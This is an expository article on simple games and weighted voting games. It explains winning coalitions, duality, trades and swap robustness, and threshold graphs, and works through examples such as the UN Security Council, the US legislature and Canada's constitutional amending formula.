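# Weighted voting games and simple games

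## What are simple games and weighted voting games?

A simple game is a mathematical model of a collective decision with two possible outcomes, such as a vote to pass or reject a proposal. The model is a list of the groups that can carry the decision if all their members support it. It leaves out everything else, including prior bargaining and the content of the proposal. A weighted voting game is a simple game in which each participant has a weight, and a proposal passes when its supporters' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. Shareholder meetings work this way, with one vote per share. So does the US Electoral College, if we treat each state as a single participant with as many votes as it has electors.

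Simple games and weighted voting games belong to cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve when they can make binding agreements. Some simple games cannot be represented by weights, and much of the theory deals with telling these apart from the weighted ones.

### Winning and losing coalitions

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to each subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. Each subset is called a coalition, and v(S) represents what its members can secure together, such as a sum of money. A simple game is a cooperative game in which v takes only the values 0 and 1, v(N) = 1, and v is monotone, meaning that v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is contained in T. Coalitions with value 1 win and those with value 0 lose. By monotonicity, a winning coalition still wins when more players join it.

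*The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) gives a four-player example small enough to check by hand. With the players renumbered, a proposal passes if player 1 supports it and either player 2 or both players 3 and 4 do too. In this game, G, five of the sixteen coalitions win: {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}.

Listing every winning coalition soon becomes impractical, since n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. Because of monotonicity, it is enough to list the minimal winning coalitions, which are the winning coalitions that lose if any single member leaves. In G, these are {1,2} and {1,3,4}. Any winning coalition can be reduced to a minimal one by removing members one at a time until no one else can leave without making it lose. So a coalition wins exactly when it contains a minimal winning coalition. Conversely, any non-empty list of non-empty coalitions, none of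 which contains another, is the list of minimal winning coalitions of exactly one simple game.

The maximal losing coalitions also determine the game. A losing coalition is maximal if it wins as soon as any outsider joins, and every losing coalition can be extended to a maximal one by adding players one at a time. In G the maximal losing coalitions are {2,3,4}, {1,3} and {1,4}, and a coalition loses exactly when one of these three contains it.

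Either list is enough to define the game, but one can be far longer than the other. *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (Freixas, Molinero and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 2n players are divided into n pairs and a coalition wins if it includes both members of some pair. The n pairs are the minimal winning coalitions. A maximal losing coalition contains one player from each pair, so there are 2ⁿ of them. With twenty players, there are 10 minimal winning coalitions and 1,024 maximal losing ones.

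### Opponents, vetoes and the dual game

A game is proper if no two disjoint coalitions both win. It is strong if a coalition and its complement (all the players outside it) never both lose. A voting rule that is not proper would let two opposed camps each pass its own proposal, while one that is not strong allows deadlock, in which neither camp can change the status quo. G is proper because every winning coalition contains player 1, so no two of them are disjoint. It is not strong, because {1,3} and {2,4} are complements and both lose. A game that is both proper and strong is called constant-sum, meaning that exactly one side wins however the players are divided into two camps.

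A veto player is one who belongs to every winning coalition, as player 1 does in G. A player is a dictator if the winning coalitions are exactly those that contain that player. Player 1 is not a dictator in G, since {1} loses. A null player never changes the result by joining a coalition, or equivalently, belongs to no minimal winning coalition. G has no null player, but players 3 and 4 would be null if the rule required only the support of players 1 and 2.

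Every simple game has a dual, in which a coalition wins exactly when its complement loses in the original game. The winning coalitions of the dual are the ones that can block a proposal in the original. The minimal ones are the complements of the maximal losing coalitions. For G these are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}, so player 1 can block alone, and player 2 can block with either 3 or 4. Taking the dual twice restores the original game. Duality also swaps the properties of being proper and strong, so the dual of G is strong but not proper. A game is constant-sum exactly when it equals its own dual.

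In the "and" of two games on the same players, a coalition wins if it wins in both games. In the "or", it wins if it wins in at least one. A legislature whose two chambers must both approve a bill is an "and". The chambers can have different members, because each chamber's members can be added to the other's game as null players. G is the "and" of a game in which player 1 is dictator and a game in which a coalition wins if it contains player 2 or both 3 and 4. It is also the "or" of a game that requires players 1 and 2 and a game that requires 1, 3 and 4. Valentiner and Volić note that duality swaps "and" and "or".

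### Weights and quotas

A simple game is weighted if there are non-negative weights w1, ..., wn and a positive quota q such that a coalition wins exactly when its members' weights add up to at least q. The usual notation is [q; w1, ..., wn].

G is weighted, with representation [5; 3, 2, 1, 1]. The minimal winning coalitions {1,2} and {1,3,4} both weigh 5, and the maximal losing coalitions {2,3,4}, {1,3} and {1,4} all weigh 4. These checks cover all sixteen coalitions because no weight is negative, so adding players to a winning coalition cannot bring it below the quota and removing players from a losing one cannot raise it to the quota.

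Changing the quota but not the weights gives some of the other games already described. At a quota of 3, the minimal winning coalitions are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}, so [3; 3, 2, 1, 1] is the dual of G. Kurz (2020), in *Are Weighted Games Sufficiently Good for Binary Voting?*, uses this game to model a family choosing its weekend activities, with the mother as player 1, the father as player 2 and two children as the other players. At a quota of 4, the game is constant-sum. In general, if whole-number weights add up to W, the dual of the game with quota q has the same weights and quota W − q + 1.

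The quota q also determines which of the two properties a weighted game must have. If q is more than half the total weight, two disjoint coalitions cannot both reach it, so the game is proper. If q is at most half the total weight, at least one of any coalition and its complement reaches it, so the game is strong. Hence every weighted game is proper or strong. Freixas and colleagues state this result and point out that a simple game in general may be neither.

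A weighted voting game never has a unique representation, because multiplying the quota and all the weights by the same positive number leaves the winning coalitions unchanged. Representations of the same game can also differ by more than scaling. The constant-sum game [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] has the same winning coalitions as [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. In both, a coalition wins if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, or if it contains players 2, 3 and 4. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable, as their equal weights in the second representation show, even though player 2 has twice the weight of player 3 in the first.

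*More on weighthed voting games* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, uses the British election of May 2010 as an example. The Conservatives won 307 seats, Labour 258 and the Liberal Democrats 57, and smaller parties shared the remaining 28. A majority needed 326. If each party votes as a bloc, Labour and the Liberal Democrats are interchangeable, despite the difference in size. Either could give the Conservatives a majority, and without the Conservatives, each would need the other to reach one. Replacing both seat totals with their average, 157.5, would not change which coalitions win. Averaging works whenever two players are interchangeable, so a weighted game always has a representation that gives such players equal weights.

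Fractions such as 157.5 are never necessary, because every weighted game has a representation in non-negative whole numbers. There are only finitely many coalitions, so a positive gap separates the heaviest losing coalition from the lightest winning one. We can put the quota in the middle of that gap and move each weight to a fraction close enough that no coalition's total crosses the quota. Multiplying everything by a common denominator then gives whole numbers. These may be large, since the general bound in the UPC slides for the largest weight is of the order of 2 to the power n log n, but a number of that size has only about n log n binary digits.

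One might hope to pick out a standard representation by taking the smallest possible whole numbers. This works for small constant-sum games but not for all. Isbell (1959), in *On the Enumeration of Majority Games*, shows that constant-sum weighted games with up to seven players have a single smallest set of weights, and then gives a twelve-player game with two minimal sets:

- 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 12, 23, 28, 31, 31, 38
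- 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11, 12, 23, 28, 31, 31, 37

Both sets of weights add up to 197, and a coalition needs at least 99 to win. The sets differ only in the fourth and last entries. Taking the smaller weight in each position gives a total of 196, which allows a 98 to 98 tie, so those weights no longer represent the game.

### The games on three players

There are eight simple games with three players, or eighteen if games that differ only in the players' names count separately. Kurz lists a weighted representation for each of the eight, so all of them are weighted. The smallest simple games that are not weighted have four players.

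| Representation | Minimal winning coalitions | Proper | Strong | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1; 1, 0, 0] | {1} | yes | yes | itself |
| [1; 1, 1, 0] | {1}, {2} | no | yes | [2; 1, 1, 0] |
| [2; 1, 1, 0] | {1,2} | yes | no | [1; 1, 1, 0] |
| [1; 1, 1, 1] | {1}, {2}, {3} | no | yes | [3; 1, 1, 1] |
| [2; 1, 1, 1] | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | yes | yes | itself |
| [3; 1, 1, 1] | {1,2,3} | yes | no | [1; 1, 1, 1] |
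| [2; 2, 1, 1] | {1}, {2,3} | no | yes | [3; 2, 1, 1] |
| [3; 2, 1, 1] | {1,2}, {1,3} | yes | no | [2; 2, 1, 1] |

Of these games, only dictatorship (first row) and simple majority are constant-sum. In the last row, player 1 has a veto but needs one partner, as in G but with one fewer player.

### The United Nations Security Council

Many real voting rules don't mention weights. The UN Security Council, for example, has fifteen members, five of them permanent. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can block it by voting against. In practice a permanent member may abstain without blocking, but a simple game doesn't allow a third option, so the usual model assumes that every member votes for or against.

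Under that assumption, a coalition wins exactly when it contains all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. Of the 32,768 coalitions, 848 win. Although the rule combines a head count with vetoes, one set of weights can express both. Ley and Merkert (2026), in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, cite a representation that gives each permanent member weight 10 and each of the others weight 1, with a quota of 54.

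To check this, it is again enough to look at the minimal winning and maximal losing coalitions. A minimal winning coalition has the five permanent members and exactly four others. There are 210 of these, and each weighs 50 + 4 = 54, exactly the quota. There are two kinds of maximal losing coalition. The first has all five permanent members but only three others, one vote short of nine. There are 120 of these, and each weighs 53. The second has every member except one permanent member. There are five of these, and each weighs only 40 + 10 = 50, although it has fourteen votes. Only the winning coalitions reach the quota, so the single weighted game reproduces the rule exactly.

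The number 10 is a matter of convenience. If a permanent member has weight a and every other member has weight 1, the minimal winning coalitions weigh 5a + 4, which can serve as the quota. A coalition of all five permanent members and only three others weighs 5a + 3, which is below the quota. A coalition missing one permanent member weighs at most 4a + 10, which is less than 5a + 4 exactly when a is greater than 6. With a = 6, the ten non-permanent members could make up for an absent permanent member, and the veto would disappear. The smallest whole number that works is therefore 7, with a quota of 39. *Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016) gives this representation for the Council.

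The game is proper because any permanent member's veto prevents two disjoint coalitions from both winning. It is not strong, because when one permanent member votes against the other fourteen members, both sides are losing coalitions.

### Origins, and the link to Boolean functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced simple games in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they gave them a chapter. They considered only constant-sum games, as Freixas, Molinero and colleagues note. John Isbell kept this restriction in the 1950s, so his "strong simple game" is what later authors call a constant-sum game, and his "majority game" is a weighted game of that kind. Kurz cites Isbell's 1956 paper *A class of majority games* for the comparison of players by influence, in which one player ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as useful to every coalition that contains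 neither.

Isbell had also shown, with H. M. Gurk, that a constant-sum game has at least as many minimal winning coalitions as non-null players. Isbell's *A class of simple games* (1958) lists all the games in which the two numbers are equal: a seven-player game built on a projective plane and an infinite family from the 1956 paper. The numbers are equal, for example, in the game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] above, which has four players and four minimal winning coalitions. By 1959 all 30 constant-sum games with at most six players had been listed, 21 of them weighted, and Isbell added the 114 weighted constant-sum games with seven players, none of whom is null.

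The broader definition, without the constant-sum condition, goes back to Lloyd Shapley. In *Simple Games*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Shapley (1954) tabulated all simple games with up to four players. In the published version, Shapley (1962) sketched applications to the US Congress and the Security Council.

Simple games can also be described as monotone Boolean functions, which have a longer history. A Boolean function takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. It is monotone if switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. Every simple game becomes such a function if input i is 1 when player i supports the proposal. *On α-roughly weighted games* (2011) defines simple games as the monotone Boolean functions that return 0 when every input is 0 and 1 when every input is 1. G corresponds to the formula "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))", and swapping "and" and "or"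 throughout gives the formula of its dual. Richard Dedekind counted the monotone Boolean functions with up to four inputs in 1897, almost half a century before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

Freixas, Freixas and Kurz set out a dictionary between the two vocabularies, part of which is as follows.

| Simple games | Boolean functions |
|---|---|
| player | variable |
| coalition | vector of zeros and ones |
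| winning coalition | true vector |
| losing coalition | false vector |
| minimal winning coalition | minimal true vector |
| maximal losing coalition | maximal false vector |
| null player | irrelevant variable |
| weighted game | threshold function |

A threshold function returns 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed threshold, and its weights may be negative. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) therefore matches weighted games one to one with the threshold functions that can be represented with non-negative weights. This restriction makes no difference for monotone functions. Adding a player with negative weight could only turn a winning coalition into a losing one, which monotonicity rules out. The player must therefore be null, as Isbell pointed out, and its weight can be replaced by zero.

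Researchers in threshold logic, a field concerned with switching circuits, studied threshold functions. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, Chow, Elgot, Winder and others obtained many of the deepest results on how to recognise them. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz write that Pradeep Dubey and Shapley were probably the first to connect that work with simple games, and that Alan Taylor and William Zwicker later restated its main theorems in terms of voters who change coalitions.

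## Why do some natural voting rules have no weights?

The family in Kurz's example could also choose its weekend activities by a different rule, under which an outing goes ahead if both parents or both children want it. With Ann and Bob as the parents and Cathrin and Dave as the children, the minimal winning coalitions are {Ann, Bob} and {Cathrin, Dave}. No choice of weights and quota reproduces this rule.

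To see why, suppose that weights a, b, c and d (for Ann, Bob, Cathrin and Dave) and a quota q did exist. The parents win together and so do the children, so

a + b ≥ q and c + d ≥ q, which add up to a + b + c + d ≥ 2q.

One parent and one child are not enough. {Ann, Cathrin} and {Bob, Dave} therefore both lose, and

a + c < q and b + d < q, which add up to a + b + c + d < 2q.

The two totals contradict each other. The argument holds for weights of any size, so no choice of weights can avoid the contradiction.

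The rule is still a combination of weighted games. With the players in the order Ann, Bob, Cathrin, Dave, it is the "or" of [2; 1, 1, 0, 0] and [2; 0, 0, 1, 1]. It is also the "and" of [2; 2, 0, 1, 1], which Ann or both children can win, and [2; 0, 2, 1, 1], which Bob or both children can win. So combining two weighted games with either "and" or "or" can produce a game that has no weights.

### Trades and swaps

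The contradiction arises because four people who form two winning pairs can regroup into two losing pairs. A trade is a list of winning coalitions whose members can regroup into an equally long list of losing coalitions, with each player appearing equally often in both lists. A coalition may appear more than once in a list. The length of a trade is the number of coalitions in each list, so the family's rule has a trade of length two.

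Any trade rules out weights, by the same addition. If the game had weights, the winning coalitions in a trade of length k would weigh at least kq in total, and the losing ones would weigh less than kq. But each player appears equally often in both totals, so the totals must be equal. Gvozdeva and Slinko (2018), in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*, therefore call a trade a "certificate of non-weightedness". Conversely, every game without weights has a trade, though it may be long.

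In the simplest trades, two winning coalitions exchange one member each, and neither member belongs to both coalitions. A game is swap robust if every such exchange leaves at least one of the two coalitions winning. Axenovich and Roy credit the concept to Taylor and Zwicker in *On the structure of minimal winning coalitions in simple voting games* (2009).

Every weighted game is swap robust. When two winning coalitions exchange one player each, the coalition that receives the heavier player weighs more than before, so it still reaches the quota. If the two players have equal weights, both coalitions still win. The family's rule is not swap robust, because if {Ann, Bob} and {Cathrin, Dave} exchange Bob and Cathrin, both pairs lose.

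Trades give a second proof that every weighted game is proper or strong, one that does not use the size of the quota. Suppose a game is neither. Since it is not proper, two disjoint coalitions both win. The complement of the first contains the second, so by monotonicity the first coalition and its complement both win. Since the game is not strong, some other coalition and its complement both lose. Each of these complementary pairs contains every player exactly once, so the players in the winning pair can be regrouped to form the losing pair. This is a trade of length two. Weighted games have no trades, so the game is not weighted.

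Freixas and colleagues describe a game that is not proper as having too many winning coalitions, and one that is not strong as having too few. A weighted game can have one of these faults but not both. The family's rule has both, because the parents can pass one plan while the children pass another, and when one parent and one child oppose the other two, neither side can pass a plan.

The same is true of all the smallest unweighted games. There are 28 simple games with four players if we ignore the players' names, and 25 of them are weighted. Kurz gives the minimal winning coalitions of the other three:

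- {1,2} and {3,4}
- {1,2}, {1,4} and {3,4}
- {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {3,4}

The first is the family's rule. In all three games, {1,2} and {3,4} win while {1,3} and {2,4} lose, so the same trade shows that none of them has weights. The last game is a small two-chamber legislature. Players 1 and 3 form one chamber, players 2 and 4 form the other, and a proposal needs at least one vote from each.

### Separate chambers

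The US federal legislature has no weights for the same reason as this smaller example. A bill becomes law if 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators support it and the president signs it. The vice president can break a tie in the Senate, and two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override a presidential veto.

Two coalitions each contain the president, 218 representatives and 51 senators, but not the vice president. They have 217 representatives and 50 senators in common, so each has one representative and one senator whom the other lacks. Both coalitions win. The first then trades its extra senator for the second's extra representative. The first now has 219 representatives but only 50 senators, and it cannot break the tie without the vice president. The second has 52 senators but only 217 representatives. Both lose, since neither is close to the majorities required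 for an override.

This swap shows that no weights for senators and representatives can reproduce the rule. If a senator weighed at least as much as a representative, the second coalition would still reach the quota after the swap, even though it had lost its House majority. If a representative weighed more, the first coalition would still reach the quota without a Senate majority.

The argument applies to any two chambers of any size that share no members and decide by counting votes, provided that each must contribute at least one vote and neither has to be unanimous. The UN Security Council also needs votes from two separate groups, its permanent and its non-permanent members. But every winning coalition contains all the permanent members, so one can never give another a permanent member it lacks in exchange for someone else. That is why the Council's rule can have weights when the rule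 for passing a US law cannot.

### Two criteria at once

A rule can also have no weights when it applies two different tests to the same players. One example is Canada's general procedure for amending its constitution, set out in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*. An amendment needs resolutions of the federal Senate and House of Commons, and the approval of the legislative assemblies of at least two-thirds of the provinces, which together must have at least half the population of all the provinces at the latest general census. There are ten provinces, so two-thirds means at least seven, and the three territories do not count. If we assume the federal chambers approve, the ten provinces are the players.

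This rule is swap robust. When two winning coalitions exchange one province each, both still have at least seven provinces. The coalition that receives the more populous province still has at least half the population, so it wins.

The rule fails when two coalitions trade two small provinces for one large one. The population figures below come from Statistics Canada's *2021 Census of Population key indicators by indicator*. These are still the latest census counts, as the 2026 counts are due on 10 February 2027, according to Statistics Canada's *Canada's population estimates, first quarter 2026* (2026). Coalitions A and B both include British Columbia, Alberta, Manitoba and Saskatchewan throughout. A also starts with Quebec, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Prince Edward Island, while B starts with Ontario, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. A then gives B both Prince Edward Island and Newfoundland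 and Labrador in exchange for Ontario.

| Coalition | Members besides the four western provinces | Provinces | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | Quebec, Newfoundland and Labrador, Prince Edward Island | 7 | 56.7% | wins |
| B before | Ontario, Nova Scotia, New Brunswick | 7 | 75.1% | wins |
| A after | Quebec, Ontario | 6 | 93.5% | loses |
| B after | Nova Scotia, New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Labrador, Prince Edward Island | 8 | 38.4% | loses |

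After the exchange, A has nearly all of the population but too few provinces, and B has more than enough provinces but too few people, so both lose. No weights can produce this result. If the two small provinces together weighed at least as much as Ontario, B would still win, and if they weighed less, A would.

The census figures also allow a simpler statement of the rule. Any seven provinces that include Ontario have at least 51.8% of the population, so they pass the population test. A coalition without Ontario needs Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, because if it lacks any one of them it has at most 49.9%. At present, an amendment therefore needs seven provinces that include either Ontario or all three of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Alberta is needed only by a narrow margin, since the eight provinces other than Ontario and Alberta are fewer than 50,000 people short of half.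 A new census could easily change this, but the trade in the table has much wider margins. Only a very different distribution of people would give the rule weights. For instance, if every group of seven provinces had at least half the population, the population test would never matter, and the rule would be a simple count of provinces.

The Government of Canada's *An Act respecting constitutional amendments* (1996) adds a requirement for some amendments. A federal minister may propose them only with the prior consent of Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, at least two of the four Atlantic provinces, and at least two of the three Prairie provinces. The consenting provinces in each of these two regions must together have at least half of the region's population.

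If we add these consents to the general procedure, Alberta becomes indispensable because it had 63% of the Prairie population in 2021, but it still needs Manitoba or Saskatchewan to join it. The Atlantic requirement is met by any two of the three larger provinces, and Prince Edward Island becomes a null player. The combined rule isn't even swap robust, because Manitoba and Saskatchewan act like one chamber that must provide at least one vote, and the three larger Atlantic provinces act like another that must provide at least two, and neither has to be unanimous.

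### Symmetry

In the legislature and in the Canadian formula, different players have different things to contribute. Weights can also fail when all the players have exactly the same position. The classic case is the seven-player game in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, which is also the projective-plane game in Isbell's 1958 list. Its players are the points of the Fano plane, the smallest projective plane, and its minimal winning coalitions are the plane's seven lines:

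{1,2,3}, {1,4,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,5} and {3,6,7}.

Any two players belong to exactly one line, and any two lines share exactly one player. In a committee with this rule, any two members could pass a proposal with the help of one particular colleague, but not with the help of any other single colleague.

The game is constant-sum. It is proper because any two lines share a player, so two disjoint coalitions cannot both contain a line. Counting the winning coalitions shows that it is also strong. Seven have three players. A winning coalition of four consists of a line and one of the four players outside it, which gives 28. All 29 coalitions of five or more players win, because the one or two players left out belong to at most five of the seven lines. The total is 64, half of the 128 coalitions, so exactly one coalition in each complementary pair wins.

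Now suppose the game had weights. Seat the players around a table in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5, 7. Each line then consists of a player, the next player around the table, and the player two seats after that. The pattern is the same from every seat, so if each player passes their weight to the next one, the new weights represent the same game with the same quota. Repeating this gives seven sets of weights. Winning coalitions reach the quota in all seven sets and losing coalitions fall short in all seven, so the average also represents the game.

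In the average, however, every player has the same weight, because each player has held each of the seven original weights exactly once. The winning coalition {1,2,3} therefore has the same total weight as the losing coalition {1,2,4}, and no more than the losing coalition {4,5,6,7}.

Gvozdeva and Slinko confirm the result with a single swap. They take the lines {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} and exchange players 2 and 4, which leaves {1,3,4} and {2,3,5}. Neither is a line, so both lose. Axenovich and Roy prove more generally that if a constant-sum game is swap robust and all its minimal winning coalitions have the same size r, then it is simple majority among 2r − 1 players, with any others null. For r = 3, this means three votes out of five. The Fano plane game has minimal winning coalitions of three players, but none of its seven players is null, so it cannot be swap robust.

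Six players are enough for a constant-sum game without weights, and von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that five are not. In an example from Gvozdeva and Slinko, any four members of a six-member committee win, and a fixed list determines which side wins each three-to-three split. In this list, {1,2,4}, {1,3,6}, {2,3,5}, {1,4,5}, {2,5,6} and {3,4,6} win against their complements, and the other four splits can go either way. Each player belongs to three of these six winning coalitions and to three of their six losing complements. The twelve coalitions therefore form a trade of length six, so no weights can represent this rule.

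### Usefulness that depends on the company

A weight adds the same amount to every coalition that its owner joins. If Bob can make some coalition win by joining it and Cathrin cannot, then Bob must be heavier than Cathrin, so there is no coalition that Cathrin can make win but Bob cannot. The same reasoning applies to groups of players, such as two small provinces compared with a large one. The rules in the table below have no weights because, in each of them, one player or group can make a coalition win where another cannot, and the reverse is true for a different coalition.

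| Rule | Who joins | Wins only with the first | Wins only with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Bob or Cathrin | Ann | Dave |
| US legislature | a senator or a representative | the president, 218 representatives and 50 senators | the president, 217 representatives and 51 senators |
| Canadian formula | Newfoundland and Labrador with Prince Edward Island, or Ontario | the four western provinces and Quebec | the four western provinces, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick |
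| Fano plane | player 2 or player 4 | players 1 and 3 | players 3 and 5 |

In each row, the usefulness of the newcomers depends on who is already in the coalition. Another senator does not help a coalition that still needs a representative, even if the same senator would help a different coalition. In the Canadian case, the reversal appears only when we compare a pair of provinces with a single one. The more populous of two provinces is always at least as useful as the other, so a one-for-one swap between two winning coalitions never makes both of them lose.

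Many rules in practical use are nevertheless weighted. Axenovich and Roy call weighted games the most common in real life. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, also consider them more intuitive and widespread than the alternatives, but name the US federal system and the Council of the European Union as real exceptions. Both claims are general impressions rather than counts of actual rules. Kurz points out that a weighted rule is easy to understand and takes only n + 1 numbers to write down for n voters.

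Rules that measure everyone on a single scale, such as shares or seniority, are weighted. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou describe a hiring committee of two full professors, two associate professors and three assistant professors. A full professor's opinion counts twice as much as an associate's, and an associate's twice as much as an assistant's. A candidate needs support equivalent to two full professors. The rule has fifteen minimal winning coalitions, but [8; 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] describes it completely. An associate professor can take the place of two assistants, whoever else supports the candidate.

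## Where do simple games arise outside voting, and which of them are weighted?

The players in a simple game can be computers, goods, cables or exam subjects instead of voters, provided that adding a player never turns success into failure. Some of these games have weights for an obvious reason. Others are the family's rule, or a related one, in a new setting.

### Pooling resources

Weights are most natural when players pool a single resource. In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), agents contribute time, money or battery power to a task. An agent's weight is the amount it contributes, the quota is the amount the task needs, and a coalition wins if it can complete the task. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same description to parliaments, where seats are the resource and forming a government is the task.

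Many tasks need fixed amounts of several resources, so an agent's contribution is a list of numbers. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014) makes this point about agents who have both time and money to give. Suppose a computing job needs 8 processors and 64 GB of memory. A group of machines can run the job only if it has enough of both, so it must win two weighted games, one for processors and one for memory. *Pseudo Polynomial Size LP Formulation for Calculating the Least Core Value* (2021) calls such a combination a vector weighted voting game.

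Whether one set of weights can replace the two depends on the machines, as these two clusters show. Machines A and B are the same in both.

| Machine | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 processors, 16 GB | 6 processors, 16 GB |
| B | 2 processors, 48 GB | 2 processors, 48 GB |
| C | 2 processors, 24 GB | 4 processors, 32 GB |
| D | 2 processors, 24 GB | 4 processors, 32 GB |

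In the first cluster, the job runs on A and B, or on A, C and D. This is the game G again, with weights [5; 3, 2, 1, 1]. Both requirements matter, since A and C together have enough processors but only 40 GB, while B, C and D have enough memory but only 6 processors. The game is weighted because the job can't run without A, and any partner supplies the two processors A lacks, so only memory then determines whether the job runs.

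In the second cluster, the job runs on A and B or on C and D, but A and C together have only 48 GB of memory, and B and D together have only 6 processors. This is the same rule as the family's, so no set of weights can represent it. A and C have two more processors than the job needs, but extra processors can't make up for missing memory. Canada's amending formula has the same structure, since each province contributes one unit of one resource and its population as the other.

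A skill is like a resource of which one unit is enough. In the skill games described in *Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011), a coalition can perform a task if its members have all the required skills between them. If a project needs a programmer and a designer, and two of each are available, the minimal winning coalitions are the four pairs of one programmer and one designer. The small two-chamber legislature has the same winning coalitions, so this game is not weighted either.

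### Bundles of goods

A simple game can also describe what one person wants. Suppose someone values a bundle of goods at 1 if it meets a need and at 0 if it does not. The goods are the players, and the minimal bundles that meet the need are the minimal winning coalitions. Monotonicity holds if the owner can ignore unneeded goods.

A baker who needs 10 kg of flour and can buy bags of various sizes has a weighted valuation, but someone who needs a working phone may not. Suppose the goods are two phones, 1 and 3, and two chargers, 2 and 4. If phone 1 works only with charger 2, and phone 3 only with charger 4, the acceptable bundles are those of the family's rule, which is unweighted. If one phone or both can use either charger, the acceptable bundles are those of the other two unweighted games on four players.

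Suppose one person has both phones and another has both chargers. Neither can make a call, but if they exchange a phone for a charger, both can. This is a trade in reverse, turning losing coalitions into winning ones, so it could not happen with a weighted valuation.

Molinero, Olsen and Serna (2018), in *On the Complexity of Exchanging*, consider the same problem for two English football clubs at risk of relegation from the Premier League. A winning coalition is a squad strong enough to stay up, and the clubs want to exchange players so that both stay up. If each player added a fixed amount to a squad's strength, and staying up required a fixed total, no exchange could save both clubs. But an exchange might well save both if one had two good goalkeepers and no striker, and the other had two strikers and no goalkeeper.

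How hard it is to find such an exchange depends on how we describe the game. Given a list of the minimal winning squads, we only need to check each pair of them against the footballers available. The problem is NP-complete if we are given only the maximal losing squads, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

### Winning pairs and threshold graphs

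The phone example belongs to a family of games in which every minimal winning coalition is a pair. In *Simple Games versus Weighted Voting Games*, Hof, Kern and colleagues (2018) call these games graphic because we can draw them as graphs. Each player is a vertex, and an edge connects the two members of each winning pair. A coalition wins if it contains both ends of some edge, and loses otherwise.

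In *Aggregation of Inequalities in Integer Programming*, Chvátal and Hammer (1975) determined which graph games are weighted while working on a different problem. They studied when a list of constraints, each allowing at most one item from some set, can be replaced by a single inequality that permits exactly the same selections. For example, a warehouse may have to keep certain pairs of chemicals apart. Each pair gives one constraint, and the forbidden selections are the winning coalitions of a graph game. If a single inequality can replace the whole list, its coefficients are weights for that game.

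Chvátal and Hammer call a graph a threshold graph if such weights exist. They proved that a graph is threshold exactly when no four of its vertices, taken with all the edges between them, form two separate edges, a path or a four-cycle. These shapes correspond to the three simple games on four players that are not weighted.

| Winning pairs | Shape | Ways to name the players | Phones and chargers |
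|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | two separate edges | 3 | each phone works only with its own charger |
| {1,2}, {1,4}, {3,4} | path | 12 | phone 1 works with both chargers |
| {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {3,4} | four-cycle | 3 | both phones work with both chargers |

The first and third games are duals of each other, and the dual of the path is another path.

A threshold graph cannot contain any of these shapes, because the four players in such a shape can make the same trade as the two phone owners, regardless of who else is in the game.

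The converse takes two steps. Suppose a graph contains none of the shapes. The first step is to show that some vertex has an edge to every other vertex or to none. Suppose there were no such vertex, and let a be a vertex with as many neighbours as any other. Some vertex c is not a neighbour of a, but c has a neighbour b. Since b has a neighbour that a lacks, namely c, and a has at least as many neighbours as b, a must also have a neighbour d, different from b, that b lacks. Then {a,d} and {b,c} are edges, while {a,c} and {b,d} are not. If neither {a,b} nor {c,d} is an edge, the four vertices form two separate edges. If one is, they form a path, and if both are, a four-cycle. All three contradict the assumption that the graph contains none of the shapes.

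We can therefore remove a vertex that has edges to all the others or to none, and repeat the argument on the remaining graph until one vertex is left. Reversing the order of removal gives an order for adding the players one at a time, in which each new player forms a winning pair with every earlier player or with none.

The second step is to assign weights as we add the players. We start with a quota of 2 and give the first player weight 1. If a newcomer wins with every earlier player, we give the newcomer a weight one below the quota, which is enough to win with any one of them but not alone. If a newcomer wins with none of them, we double the quota and all the existing weights and give the newcomer weight 1. Every losing coalition was at least 1 short of the quota, so after doubling it is at least 2 short, and the newcomer cannot make it win.

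| Newcomer | Wins with earlier players | Weights so far | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | none | 2, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | all | 2, 1, 3 | 4 |
| 4 | none | 4, 2, 6, 1 | 8 |
| 5 | all | 4, 2, 6, 1, 7 | 8 |

In the final game, the lightest winning pairs, {2,3} and {4,5}, each weigh 8. The maximal losing coalitions, {1,2,4}, {3,4} and {5}, each weigh 7.

The theorem means that a graph game has weights whenever it is swap robust. This is not true of simple games in general, since the Canadian formula is swap robust but has no weights. The theorem also makes graph games easy to test. Chvátal and Hammer point out that we only need to know how many neighbours each vertex has to work out which vertices we can remove at each stage.

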